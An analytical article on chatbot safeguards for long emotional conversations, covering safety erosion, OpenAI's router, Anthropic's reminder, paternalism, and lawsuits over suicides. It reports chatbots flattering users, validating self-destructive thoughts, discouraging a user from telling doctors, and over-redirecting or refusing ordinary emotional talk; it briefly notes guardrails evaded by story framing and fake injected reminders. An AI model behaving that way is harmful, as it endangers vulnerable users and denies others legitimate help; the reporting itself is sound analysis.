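# Long-conversation safeguards in chatbots: protection, autonomy and helpfulness

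## What long-conversation safeguards do and why they became disputed

A long-conversation safeguard is any measure meant to keep a chatbot safe as a conversation lengthens. Developers train some safeguards into the language model itself, such as a certain way of responding to a mention of suicide. They add others to the product around the model, such as a pop-up that suggests a break or a filter that scans incoming messages. The dispute mostly concerns emotional conversations, and whether a chatbot that interrupts, redirects or refuses a person in distress protects that person or talks down to them.

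OpenAI wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. ChatGPT may correctly point to a suicide hotline when someone first mentions intent, but many messages later give an answer that goes against the safeguards. OpenAI published this on 26 August 2025, the day the parents of Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old who had died by suicide, sued the company.

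OpenAI attached no figures to this admission, but some figures for erosion (the weakening of a chatbot's safe behaviour over many messages) came later. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues, 2026), a viewpoint article by psychiatrists and other researchers, describes a test that OpenAI released in October 2025. The test dealt with suicide and self-harm and ran to 40 turns, each consisting of one message and one reply. The August version of GPT-5 gave a smaller share of desirable answers as the number of earlier messages rose, while the October version held steadier. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, OpenAI put the updated model's reliability in longer and harder conversations at over 95 per cent. OpenAI was assessing its own product by its own standard of a good answer.

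Some models respond more cautiously as a conversation goes on. *"AI Psychosis" in Context* (2026) tested five models on the same escalating conversation with a deluded user, at three lengths, and had human raters code the replies. GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro did badly and tended to get worse as the conversation grew longer. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant did well, and their safety interventions became stronger with the longer history. Erosion is therefore common enough to worry about, but not inevitable in long conversations.

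Microsoft had faced a version of the problem in February 2023, when its new Bing chatbot produced disturbing material late in a long session with the journalist Kevin Roose. Microsoft then capped conversations at 5 turns per session and 50 per day. *The new Bing & Edge* explained that very long sessions can confuse the model, and the company added that only about 1 per cent of conversations had 50 or more messages. After the fifth turn, the user had to start a new topic with the context cleared. A cap like this prevents erosion over a long conversation, but it also denies long conversations to users who want them. Within days Microsoft raised the limits to 6 turns per session and 60 per day, as Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further* reported. By the end of March users had 20 turns per session, according to Tech Newsday's *Microsoft increases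 Bing Chat's session limit* (2023).

### The interventions, from mildest to most intrusive

Later remedies allow long conversations but intervene within them. The mildest is the break reminder, which pauses the conversation without refusing to continue. OpenAI shows one during very long ChatGPT sessions. Some interruptions, however, are not designed features. Fortune's *Claude is telling users to go to sleep mid-session* (2026) reported that nobody, including Claude's maker, Anthropic, seemed to fully understand the behavior.

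Developers can also insert instructions for the model to read, which change its replies without showing the user a pop-up. A safety router intervenes more strongly by passing a sensitive message to a different, more cautious model.

Redirection means urging the user to seek help outside the conversation, such as from a crisis line, a clinician or a friend. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to refer people who express suicidal intent to the 988 line in the United States, to Samaritans in the United Kingdom and to an international directory elsewhere. Anthropic supplements Claude's training with a classifier, a small AI model that scans active conversations on Claude's website for possible suicidal thoughts and for fiction centred on suicide or self-harm. When it detects either, a banner appears with helplines and the option of chatting with a trained professional, and the conversation can continue underneath.

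Chatbots can refuse a request or subject to different degrees. OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give a partial or high-level answer where a full one would be unsafe, and it also runs classifiers that block some replies outright. Anthropic instructs Claude not to give users who have mentioned distress information they could use for self-harm, and to talk about the distress instead. The most extreme form is what Morrin and colleagues call a hard refusal, in which the chatbot stops abruptly once a topic such as suicide comes up.

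A chatbot can also end the chat. Anthropic says that when Claude does so, the user can send no more messages in that conversation but can open a new one immediately or edit an earlier message to start a new branch. Anthropic's rules for this tool are not all public. When the programmer Simon Willison asked Claude about them, it answered that it would end a chat at the user's confirmed request, or as a last resort against persistently abusive or harmful behaviour, after several attempts to redirect and a clear warning (Willison, 2026, *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*). A model's account of its own instructions is weak evidence, but if this one is right, the tool is meant for abuse, and distress alone would not trigger it.

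The most intrusive measure is to alert another person. In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), OpenAI promised to notify parents who link their account to a teenager's when its system detects that the teenager is in acute distress. For adults, it had said only that it was exploring an opt-in contact whom ChatGPT could reach in severe cases. Human reviewers read conversations involving threats to others and may refer an imminent threat of serious physical harm to the police, but OpenAI said in August 2025 that it was not referring self-harm cases, out of respect for users' privacy.

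This ranking is based on how much control each measure takes from the user. A ranking by visibility would look different, because anyone can see a break reminder and close it, but users may not notice a router or an inserted instruction even when it changes every sentence of the reply. Much of the anger about routers and inserted instructions comes from these unnoticed changes.

### How OpenAI's router works

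ChatGPT already had a router that used the context of a conversation to choose between a fast chat model and a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. On 2 September 2025, OpenAI announced that if the system detected signs of acute distress, it would send the conversation to a reasoning model such as GPT-5-thinking, whichever model the user had selected. OpenAI justified the change by saying that, in its tests, reasoning models followed safety guidelines more consistently and were harder to trick.

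By the end of the month the company was testing the system on users, and Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explained it in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced. From that statement the sequence runs roughly as follows:

1. The user sends a message, and the router assesses it.
2. If the conversation has touched on a sensitive or emotional topic, the router may hand that message to a reasoning model or to GPT-5, which writes the reply.
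3. The router assesses the next message afresh. The switch is temporary, so the default model can take over again.
4. If the user asks which model is active, ChatGPT answers.

The trigger for switching models had widened in those few weeks. OpenAI's announcement gave acute distress as its example, while Turley spoke of "sensitive and emotional topics", which covers much of ordinary life. The Decoder pointed out the change and cited one user's technical review, in which harmless personal messages and questions about the chatbot's persona also triggered the switch. One user's tests cannot show how often this happened, but they are consistent with the broader wording. The site also reported that users were not told of a switch unless they asked. That seems to have changed, at least in part. In *Behavior regression in GPT-4o narrative and psychological depth (Oct 2025)*, a thread on OpenAI's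 user forum, a participant quotes the company as saying that a note reading "Used GPT-5" sometimes appears under a rerouted reply. By then subscribers were already complaining of "silent overrides", a phrase that TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* repeated.

According to Turley, the router responds to what a conversation is about, not how many messages it contains. Using it against erosion assumes that a more cautious model will behave well even when it takes over a conversation that has already gone wrong. OpenAI's announcement contained no test of this, but Anthropic ran a similar test. It took real conversations in which users had expressed mental health struggles or thoughts of suicide or self-harm, and had newer models continue them from the middle. Older Claude models had sometimes handled these conversations poorly, and a model that continues one reads the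 earlier replies as its own and tends to stay consistent with them. Recovery was possible but depended heavily on which model took over. Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91 per cent of the time, Sonnet 4.5 73 per cent, and the older Opus 4.1 only 36 per cent.

Another drawback of the message-by-message design is that someone who drifts in and out of a painful subject, as grieving people do, may get replies that alternate between two models with different styles.

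### How Anthropic's long conversation reminder works

Anthropic keeps the same model and repeats its instructions. Every conversation with Claude on Anthropic's website and apps begins with a system prompt, a long text of instructions that the model reads before the user's first message. As the conversation grows, more text separates those instructions from the model's next reply. The reminder puts guidance close to that reply again.

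Anthropic's *Indicaciones del sistema de Claude Opus 4.5* (2026), a Spanish-language page with the prompt in English, lists a "long_conversation_reminder" among several notices that the company may send to the model when a classifier fires or some other condition is met. According to the prompt dated 18 January 2026, the reminder is meant to help Claude "remember its instructions over long conversations". Anthropic adds it to the end of the person's message and tells Claude to follow it if relevant and otherwise continue normally.

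A user could exploit this arrangement by typing a fake reminder in the same place. Anthropic therefore tells Claude to be cautious about tagged text in a user's message, and promises that genuine reminders will never loosen Claude's restrictions.

The prompts do not include the text of the reminder or the conversation length at which Anthropic adds it. Unverified copies that users have posted online instruct the model to drop flattery, criticise dubious theories, and watch for signs of mania or psychosis and raise them openly. That last instruction also appears in Anthropic's published system prompt, so that part is not in doubt. The complaint is about the sudden change of manner. Fitzgerald's *The Long Conversation Problem* describes a collaborator that abruptly turns into a hostile critic.

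Anthropic still lists the reminder in its *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), dated 1 September, and its *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), dated 9 November. The wording in both is nearly the same as in January. These listings show that the company may send the reminder, but not how often it does or whether the text has softened since the first complaints. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company also publishes only one version of the core prompt for current models, the one it uses in some chats with web search turned off.

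### Autonomy and two kinds of paternalism

Critics call these measures paternalistic, and defenders sometimes accept the word. It covers two different things, which philosophers distinguished long before chatbots existed.

Gerald Dworkin, in *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988), treats autonomy as a person's capacity to reflect on their own desires and to endorse or change them in the light of what they value. A man who wants a cigarette and considers whether he wishes to be a smoker is exercising autonomy, whether or not he then lights up. In his earlier *Paternalism* (1972), Dworkin describes paternalism as interference with someone's liberty for reasons that concern only that person's own good.

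John Stuart Mill objected to most such interference. In *On Liberty* (1859) he argued that society may compel an adult to prevent harm to others, but that the adult's own good is not a sufficient reason. He allowed an exception. If a man is about to step onto a bridge he does not know is unsafe, and there is no time to warn him, a bystander may seize him and turn him back, since "he does not desire to fall into the river". Joel Feinberg built on this case in *Harm to Self* (1986). Soft paternalism interferes with a choice only because it may be uninformed, impaired or not truly voluntary, as when a passer-by grabs a tourist who is stepping off the kerb while looking the wrong way. Hard paternalism interferes with an informed and voluntary choice for the chooser's own good. A motorcycle helmet law is hard paternalism towards a rider who knows the odds and would still rather ride without a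 helmet.

Mill's principle permits reviewing threats against other people, which is not paternalism. It also doesn't rule out alerts to parents, because Mill did not extend it to minors. The difficult cases involve adults who pose a risk to themselves.

The same prompt to stop and rest, shown at three in the morning after four hours of conversation, can be soft paternalism towards one adult and hard paternalism towards another. Suppose one user resembles a case OpenAI describes, and believes after two nights without sleep that he is invincible and can drive around the clock. Interrupting him is soft paternalism, because exhaustion has probably impaired his judgement about whether to continue. Another user is a nurse who works nights, is wide awake, and has chosen these hours to write about her mother's death. Interrupting her is hard paternalism, because her judgement is sound and the prompt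 challenges it with someone else's idea of what is good for her.

A prompt that she can close with one click interferes very little, and Mill did not object to advice or even pleading. The distinction matters more with stronger interventions, such as when the system replaces the model she selected, refuses the subject or shuts the chat. Feinberg also allows a brief intervention to find out whether a choice is voluntary. That would justify asking the nurse once whether she is all right, but not asking again every ten minutes after she has answered.

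To apply any of this, a company has to know which of the two people it is dealing with, but it can judge only from what they write. Morrin and colleagues, several of whom are practising psychiatrists, warn that nobody can reliably read a mental state from a transcript, because people in very different conditions can write much the same sentences. Anthropic's prompts contain the same tension. Claude is supposed to treat the user as a capable adult and respect informed decisions. But "in ambiguous cases", and most long emotional conversations are ambiguous, it is also supposed to try to ensure that the person is happy and approaching things in a healthy way.

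People have taken three positions on this difficulty. Some want companies to step in when a long conversation shows signs of danger, others would let adults decide for themselves, and a third group would have the chatbot stay in the conversation and handle it better. They disagree on four questions: whether long emotional conversations weaken a user's judgement, whether redirection helps people in crisis or leaves them without support, how much harm false alarms do, and whether training chatbots for engagement causes the erosion.

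## The case for stepping in

Bereaved families and their lawyers make the case for intervention most forcefully. Some clinicians and legislators agree, as do the developers up to a point. Soha Habib's son Mathias died by suicide in April 2026, aged fifteen, about three weeks after he allegedly asked ChatGPT about ending his life. "ChatGPT had twenty-three days to warn a mother, but it never did," she said, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026). She accuses the company of having information she lacked and failing to act on it.

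Her accusation rests on an argument with four premises:

1. Risk can build across many messages, none of which looks alarming alone.
2. The person at risk may be the last to see it.
3. The company can see the whole conversation, which relatives and doctors usually cannot.
4. A missed crisis may be irreversible, while an unwanted interruption usually is not.

Supporters conclude that the company should step in before it is sure that anything is wrong.

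Whether risk builds in this way, and whether users fail to see it, are empirical questions. One reason users might miss it, according to the psychiatrist Hamilton Morrin, is that chatbots tend towards sycophancy, meaning that they agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. In Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine*, Morrin calls the result "a sort of echo chamber for one". But Morrin was describing delusions, and people in despair often know that something is wrong. Interfering with them when their judgement is sound would be hard rather than soft paternalism.

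The company has the transcript, but whether its software can recognise danger in it is a harder empirical question. Comparing a missed crisis with an unwanted interruption is partly a value judgement, since someone has to decide how many interruptions are acceptable to prevent one death.

The argument also assumes that stepping in helps, which its supporters often leave unstated. Let p be the chance that a conversation ends in irreversible harm if nobody intervenes, e the share of such harms that an intervention would prevent, L the badness of the harm, and C the badness of one interruption. As a rough calculation, interrupting is worthwhile when p × e × L is greater than C. Suppose a death is a million times worse than an unwanted interruption, and interruptions prevent one death in ten. The company should then interrupt whenever the risk is above 1 in 100,000, which would include many people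 who are merely sad. If interruptions prevent nothing, no level of risk justifies them, and if they drive people away from help, e is negative and the argument counts against stepping in.

### What supporters want companies to do

Ranjit Singh and Livia Garofalo, researchers at the non-profit institute Data & Society, argue in Undark's *AI Chatbots Need Guardrails to Protect Users' Mental Health* that a chatbot in an emotionally sensitive conversation should meet certain obligations whether or not anyone calls the conversation therapy. When a user mentions self-harm, sinks further into despair or shows signs of psychosis, they want the chatbot to stop mirroring delusions and connect the user to a crisis line, a clinic or a licensed professional. They also want frequent reminders that the user is talking to an AI, and a record of every risk the chatbot detected and what it did next, so that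 independent reviewers can find failures.

Researchers at Stanford University (2026) who studied delusional spirals want lawmakers to treat them as a public health problem. They call for standards on flagging sensitive conversations and clear rules on when to escalate a crisis.

In *Why AI should be able to hang up on you* (2025), an essay for MIT Technology Review, the journalist James O'Donnell argued for a more drastic measure, letting chatbots end harmful conversations. He objects that companies have largely avoided such features, even though chatbots can produce humanlike, authoritative text endlessly. Hanging up would stop a chatbot from feeding a delusion further, but it would not bring in anyone else to help the user, and Mrs Habib's complaint is that nobody woke her. The four premises support involving another person more directly than they support ending the chat.

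### Raine v. OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine allege that ChatGPT validated their son Adam's "most harmful and self-destructive thoughts", according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. They also allege that OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content, 23 of them with more than 90 per cent confidence, and that the conversations continued. If that is right, the software detected the danger, and the failure was in not acting on the flags.

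The Raines rely on strict product liability, which requires a plaintiff to show that a product was defective and caused harm, but not that the maker was careless. According to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), they argue that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect. They also allege that it failed to disengage, and that a design meant to hold users' attention conflicted with its safety protocols.

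OpenAI denies the allegations. It says that if anything caused Adam's death, it was his own "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT. It also says that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he tried to circumvent the guardrails. A panel at Harvard Law School said he did so by claiming that he was only telling a story.

OpenAI cites the hundred referrals as evidence that the safeguard worked as intended. The parents can cite them as evidence that the system kept detecting a crisis and kept giving a response that was not working. A human helper whose advice had failed ten times would probably try something else. OpenAI's use of the word "unforeseeable" is also hard to reconcile with its admission about long conversations. Evidence would be needed to establish how much the company knew while Adam was still using the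 product.

No court has yet weighed that evidence. On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy granted a petition to coordinate twelve cases against OpenAI, including *Raine*, under one judge. The San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) paused all twelve until a trial judge took over, and records that OpenAI supported the petition and Matthew Raine opposed it. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* reports that, around that time, the court had not resolved whether OpenAI owed a duty, whether ChatGPT was defective or whether it caused the death. By December the proceeding had grown to 33 lawsuits, according to The San Francisco Focal's local news report *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

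In April 2026, a federal judge let a related suit go ahead over a man who killed his mother and then himself. According to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, the judge decided only that the suit could run alongside a similar case in state court.

### The suit over Mathias Habib

Mathias Habib's family says he had used ChatGPT for nearly three years for occasional questions about homework, cameras and hiking routes. In January 2026 he decided to read Marcus Aurelius and began by asking ChatGPT whether Stoicism was a cult. The family alleges that over the next three months ChatGPT steered him from Stoicism towards nihilism and reinforced troubling ideas about life and death, although it had access to his age. At about 2:10 a.m. on 30 March, they say, he asked it directly about ending his life. ChatGPT did not alert his parents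 or the authorities. He died on 22 April, and the family alleges that ChatGPT helped him that night to schedule an Instagram post for after his death.

The weaker of the family's two allegations concerns the gradual drift. It fits the premise that risk builds slowly, but the January messages about Stoicism gave a system no good reason to intervene, since many teenagers read philosophy, including Nietzsche. The allegation about the following 23 days is stronger because, if the family's account is accurate, he asked the question plainly and no subtle detection was needed.

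That allegation is about warning other people, so no message shown to the boy would have addressed it. Since OpenAI's promised alerts go only to parents with linked accounts, the case may depend partly on whether the Habibs had linked theirs, and on whether the company owes anything to parents who have not.

The case also shows why counting messages may miss the danger. In a statement published by Tech Justice Law (2026), one of the two organisations representing the family, Mathias's father speaks of "a few conversations with ChatGPT over three months". The family also says that police investigators named prolonged exposure to these conversations as a contributing factor. Both descriptions can be accurate if the exposure was spread over many weeks, in which case limiting the length of each chat would have changed little.

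Tech Justice Law announced the suit and two others on 16 October 2026, and expected all three to join the coordinated proceeding. The family wants damages and restrictions on children's access to ChatGPT until an independent party has verified its safety.

### Adults among the plaintiffs

The argument for protection is easiest to accept for children, but most of the people who died in the early cases were adults. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a post on a blog written mostly by law professors, lists the ages of those who died in the five wrongful-death claims that the petition described as 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48.

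A newer case complicates the premise that the user is the last to see the risk. Wan Bowen, a 31-year-old software engineer with severe epilepsy, asked ChatGPT about reducing her medication. Her parents allege that it drew up a schedule for stopping altogether and at times encouraged her not to tell her doctors. According to a New York Times review of her chats, summarised in City News Service's *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper*, she expressed concern at least 158 times, and ChatGPT sometimes reassured her. If that account is right, she noticed the danger and the chatbot talked her out of taking it seriously. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said it involved an older model that is no longer available. No court had ruled on the allegations when the article appeared.

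Her case supports stepping in for a different reason. An adult who acts on false reassurance is making an uninformed choice, so correcting the reassurance respects her judgement more than leaving it alone does.

### The eight state lawsuits

On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, each in their own state's courts (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*, 2026). The states were Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia (Associated Press, *States Sue OpenAI, Saying its Popular Chatbot is Hurting Children*, 2026). Florida had sued in June.

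These suits rest mainly on consumer-protection law. The states allege that OpenAI sold ChatGPT as safe while designing it to encourage emotional dependence and reinforce delusions, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Sued by 8 States Over ChatGPT Safety Concerns*. Such a claim focuses on what the company told the public, so it may avoid some of the difficulty of proving what caused a particular death. The states also make demands that have little to do with emotional conversations, such as barring OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can show that they are aligned with human values, according to The Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'*.

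OpenAI answers that it has built age-specific protections that many other AI products lack. The allegations may all predate the version of ChatGPT for teenagers that it introduced in August 2026, according to an Associated Press report published by Arab News, *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children*. The states reply that it is far from clear that the current version is less dangerous. Common Sense Media, a watchdog group, had said the week before that some of the new protections did not work as intended.

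OpenAI also claims that half of the teenagers who use ChatGPT for conversation take a break when it reminds them to (McLaughlin, 2026, *States Sue OpenAI, Claiming ChatGPT Gives Young Users Dangerous Advice*). The company's figure doesn't show how long the breaks last or which teenagers take them, and a teenager in crisis at two in the morning may well be among those who keep chatting.

### OpenAI's update for risk that emerges over time

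OpenAI accepts that risk can build across messages. Its *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), published on 14 May, explains that a request can look ordinary by itself but mean something quite different after earlier signs of distress. The update covers suicide, self-harm and harm to others.

OpenAI trained ChatGPT to connect earlier warning signs with later requests in the same conversation. To make such connections across conversations, it added "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier conversations written by a model it trained for safety reasoning. The company says it keeps these notes for a limited time, without saying how long, and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised on when the system should write a note and how far back it should look.

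When warning signs accumulate, ChatGPT is supposed to calm the situation, withhold harmful details and guide the person towards support. OpenAI announced no new alerts to relatives with the update, so the update would not have addressed Mrs Habib's complaint even if OpenAI had released it a month earlier.

OpenAI reports that in its tests of long single conversations, safe responses improved by 50 per cent in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16 per cent in cases of harm to others. In tests across several conversations with GPT-5.5 Instant, the default model at the time, the gains were 39 per cent for suicide and self-harm and 52 per cent for harm to others. These percentages are hard to interpret without the starting rates. An improvement of 50 per cent could mean a rise from 60 safe replies in every hundred to 90, or from 20 to 30, which would still leave most replies unsafe. OpenAI also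 wrote the test conversations to be difficult and decided what counted as a safe reply.

The company also checked the notes, which scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy in more than 4,000 evaluations. The lower score matters because an inaccurate note about someone's state of mind could affect unrelated conversations. OpenAI found no meaningful user preference between everyday replies written with the notes and those written without them, but an average over ordinary chats can hide the effect on the few users whom a note misdescribes.

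### What the law requires

California's companion-chatbot law, Senate Bill 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers AI systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs over repeated interactions, but exempts bots that companies use only for purposes such as customer service. It is debatable whether the law covers a general assistant like ChatGPT, though people clearly use ChatGPT to meet social needs.

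Operators owe some duties to users of any age. They may offer a companion chatbot only if they maintain a protocol for preventing it from producing content about suicide or self-harm. They must publish the protocol, which must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. Operators must also disclose that the chatbot is an AI wherever a reasonable person might think otherwise.

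Operators have additional duties to users they know are minors. During a continuing conversation, the chatbot must by default remind a minor at least every three hours to take a break and that it is not human. Operators must also take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material. The law does not require them to give adults break reminders or to warn a minor's parents. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

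China's rules on human-like AI services have been in force since 15 July 2026. The draft that the Cyberspace Administration of China published for comment in December 2025 went well beyond California's law in protecting adults. It required services to remind users of any age to pause after two hours of continuous use. If a user explicitly spoke of carrying out suicide or self-harm, a human had to take over the conversation and contact a guardian or emergency contact. The draft also required companies to get a guardian's consent before offering minors emotional companionship. These provisions may have changed before the rules took effect.

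California requires companies to tell a person in crisis where to find help, while the Chinese draft would have required companies to get that help themselves. The Chinese approach fits better with the premise that the user may be the last to see the risk. But it also requires companies to know who a user's relatives are and to have staff read private conversations, which many adults would consider a serious drawback.

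American courts may still impose a duty to warn. *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits* (Field, 2026) reports that OpenAI, sued over a mass shooting in Canada, argues that it should not have a psychotherapist's duty to alert the authorities to credible threats. In a case over a shooting at Florida State University, it has argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned (Curley, 2026, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). Both cases concern violence against others, but the reasoning matters for self-harm too. Having a transcript is different from knowing what someone will do, and people who argue for protection sometimes confuse the two.

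### The objection that liability rewards visible caution

Critics of the lawsuits can object that fear of liability leads companies to look careful without being more helpful. A crisis-line message takes almost no effort to send, and it leaves a record that a lawyer can show to a jury. OpenAI's defence in *Raine* already relies on such a record, though Adam died despite the messages. California's law adds to the incentive by requiring operators, from July 2027, to report each year how many crisis referrals they issued, a figure that doesn't show whether anyone reached help.

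The lawsuits also push companies to avoid only one kind of mistake. Families sue when a chatbot fails to act and someone dies, but hardly anyone will sue because a chatbot gave them a hotline number when they wanted to talk, even if thousands found the reply useless. A company that responds only to its legal risk will therefore redirect users too often, and may decide that refusing emotional conversations is safest.

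Supporters of liability reply that companies have little reason to act without it. Kris Kobach, the attorney general of Kansas, said that AI companies "are asked to police themselves" and that OpenAI has done it poorly. OpenAI promised parental controls within days of the Raines' suit, which gives this argument some support. The timing doesn't prove that the suit was the reason, because OpenAI says it had been working with mental health experts for some time. The social media cases offer a closer parallel. In August 2026 Meta agreed to stronger child-safety measures on Facebook and Instagram as part of an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state.

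The effect of liability depends on what the courts hold companies liable for. The objection would be right if the test were whether a hotline number appeared, but the plaintiffs in the coordinated cases mostly attack ChatGPT's design, including its memory for intimate details, its human-like manner and its sycophancy. Adding crisis messages would not fix a defect of that kind. Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation* describes a June 2026 ruling based on similar reasoning, in which a California judge upheld a verdict against Meta and YouTube. The judge found substantial evidence that Instagram's design had harmed the plaintiff regardless of its content. Meta expects to overturn the ruling on appeal.

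This reply works only if courts treat a chatbot as a product, because product liability does not normally extend to services. OpenAI has called ChatGPT a "software based service" in the coordinated cases, and according to The National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026), that description would decide the matter if a court accepted it. The families would then have to rely more on showing that OpenAI was careless, and a log of a hundred referrals would be more useful to its lawyers.

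## The case for letting adults decide

A nurse who uses a chatbot at three in the morning to write about her mother's death harms nobody, so under Mill's harm principle nobody may stop her for her own good. Law and medicine already presume that an adult is competent until someone shows otherwise, and a competent adult may refuse even life-saving treatment. Defenders of her freedom start from the same presumption, and they don't think sadness or staying up late is enough to rebut it.

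Supporters of user autonomy also reject weighing total harms and benefits to justify stepping in. They argue that a company may not trade away a user's authority over her private life, just as a doctor may not sedate a hundred unwilling patients because one of them might otherwise come to harm. In practice, a crude rule about emotional talk will probably catch mostly people who are in no danger, since OpenAI itself contrasts the hundreds of millions of safe interactions people have each day with the much rarer ones that call for caution.

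A defender of autonomy can still accept soft paternalism. They can agree that someone in a manic episode needs protection, but insist that the company have a good reason to think a particular user needs it.

### Four complaints and their remedies

Critics of the safeguards often make four complaints in one breath, although each calls for a different remedy:

1. The intervention overrides a competent adult's choice. An opt-out would answer this.
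2. It happens without notice. A label on the reply would answer this, even for a user who could not refuse the switch.
3. It treats length or emotion as a symptom. This calls for a narrower trigger, because a label would only inform users that the system had misread them.
4. It gives a company authority over a private matter. No setting fully answers this, since a company that grants a setting can withdraw it. Only outside rules could, such as a law making the conversations confidential.

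OpenAI's chief executive, Altman (2025), endorsed part of the complaint about privacy in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, arguing that conversations with AI deserve the kind of protection society gives to talks with a doctor or lawyer. He made exceptions for the most serious risks, including threats to someone's life, which automated systems may pass to human reviewers.

### The protest against OpenAI's router

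By 27 September 2025, some ChatGPT users had noticed that a stricter model than the one they had selected was answering their personal messages. To find out why, the pseudonymous Lex (2025) examined 48 exchanges in *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*. Lex had named the chatbot Nexus. The request "Distil that last reply for me" went to the selected model, but "That's amazing, Nexus. Distil it now for me" went to a model labelled "gpt-5-chat-safety". Both are requests for the same summary, so the praise and the name may well have caused the switch. But a single pair from one user's log cannot rule out other causes, and Lex goes much too far in calling the evidence irrefutable.

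The petition *Bring Back Full Creative Freedom in ChatGPT*, created the same day, asked OpenAI to tell users whenever it rerouted them and to give them an opt-out or "Adult Mode". It says, "We're not asking to remove safeguards, we're asking for a choice," but an opt-out would remove the safeguard for anyone who used it. The petition also warned that emotionally vulnerable users would get shallow replies when they needed connection. This argument about what helps vulnerable people is in tension with the claim that the users concerned are competent adults who need no looking after.

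In a reply that Willison reproduced, Nick Turley compared the switch to ChatGPT's existing practice of sending difficult questions to a reasoning model. He said ChatGPT would name the active model when asked, which only partly answered the complaint about notice, and he offered no opt-out. His comparison also held for less time than he may have expected, because in December OpenAI stopped automatically sending difficult questions to the reasoning model for free users and Go plan subscribers, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*.

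Users were still angry in November, when OpenAI invited questions on Reddit about GPT-5.1. According to The Decoder, the thread drew more than 1,200 comments within hours, most of them sharply critical. Users said venting about work or fighting a battle in Dungeons & Dragons could trigger the router. Some neurodivergent users, who relied on ChatGPT to organise their thoughts, said its unpredictability made it harder to use, and one accused OpenAI of discrimination.

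Petitions and forum posts show that some people feel strongly, but they don't measure how many users agree. The router petition gathered at least 3,850 signatures, a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's user base, and The Decoder points out that the people on that forum are unusually engaged and technical. Still, users who didn't complain weren't necessarily content, because some may not have known that the system had switched their model.

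### What Altman meant by treating adults like adults

The petitioners asked OpenAI to keep its promise to "treat adult users like adults". In Altman's essay, published eleven days before the petition, the phrase means extending freedom as far as possible without causing harm or undermining anyone else's freedom. He distinguishes what ChatGPT should do by default from what it should do when an adult asks. It should not flirt much by default, but it should if an adult wants it to. It should not give instructions for suicide by default, but it should help an adult write a story in which a character dies by suicide. It would not flirt with teenagers or help them write such a story.

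In October Altman announced that verified adults would be able to generate erotica, and critics objected. He replied that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world", Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*. He said in the same post that the company would still respond appropriately to users in mental-health crises and help people achieve their long-term goals "without being paternalistic". Nolan (2025) reported in *Sam Altman wants to ‘treat adults like adults’* that Altman called erotica just one example of wider freedom for adults.

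Altman's promise therefore always had an exception for people in crisis. The petitioners had a fair point if the router was diverting affectionate chatter, which the freedom he described clearly includes. But he never said that adults could decide for themselves whether they were in crisis, and a full opt-out from the router would let them do that.

### GPT-4o's retirement and the missing adult mode

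Much of the protest came from people attached to one model, GPT-4o. OpenAI withdrew it in August 2025, restored it after subscribers objected, and retired it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. OpenAI (2026) gave fifteen days' notice and said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. If that figure covers all ChatGPT users, it understates the model's popularity among paying customers, for whom OpenAI had restored it. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, the model remained available through the API, the interface for software developers, but that is little help to people who only know the app.

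Autonomy was a theme of the #Keep4o campaign, but most posts were about something else. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analysed 1,482 posts and found that loss of choice and control was a recurring theme. "I want to be able to pick who I talk to," one user wrote. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) assigned 9.69 per cent of roughly 57,400 classifiable posts to user rights and AI governance. About three times as many dealt with people's experiences of GPT-4o or their trust in OpenAI.

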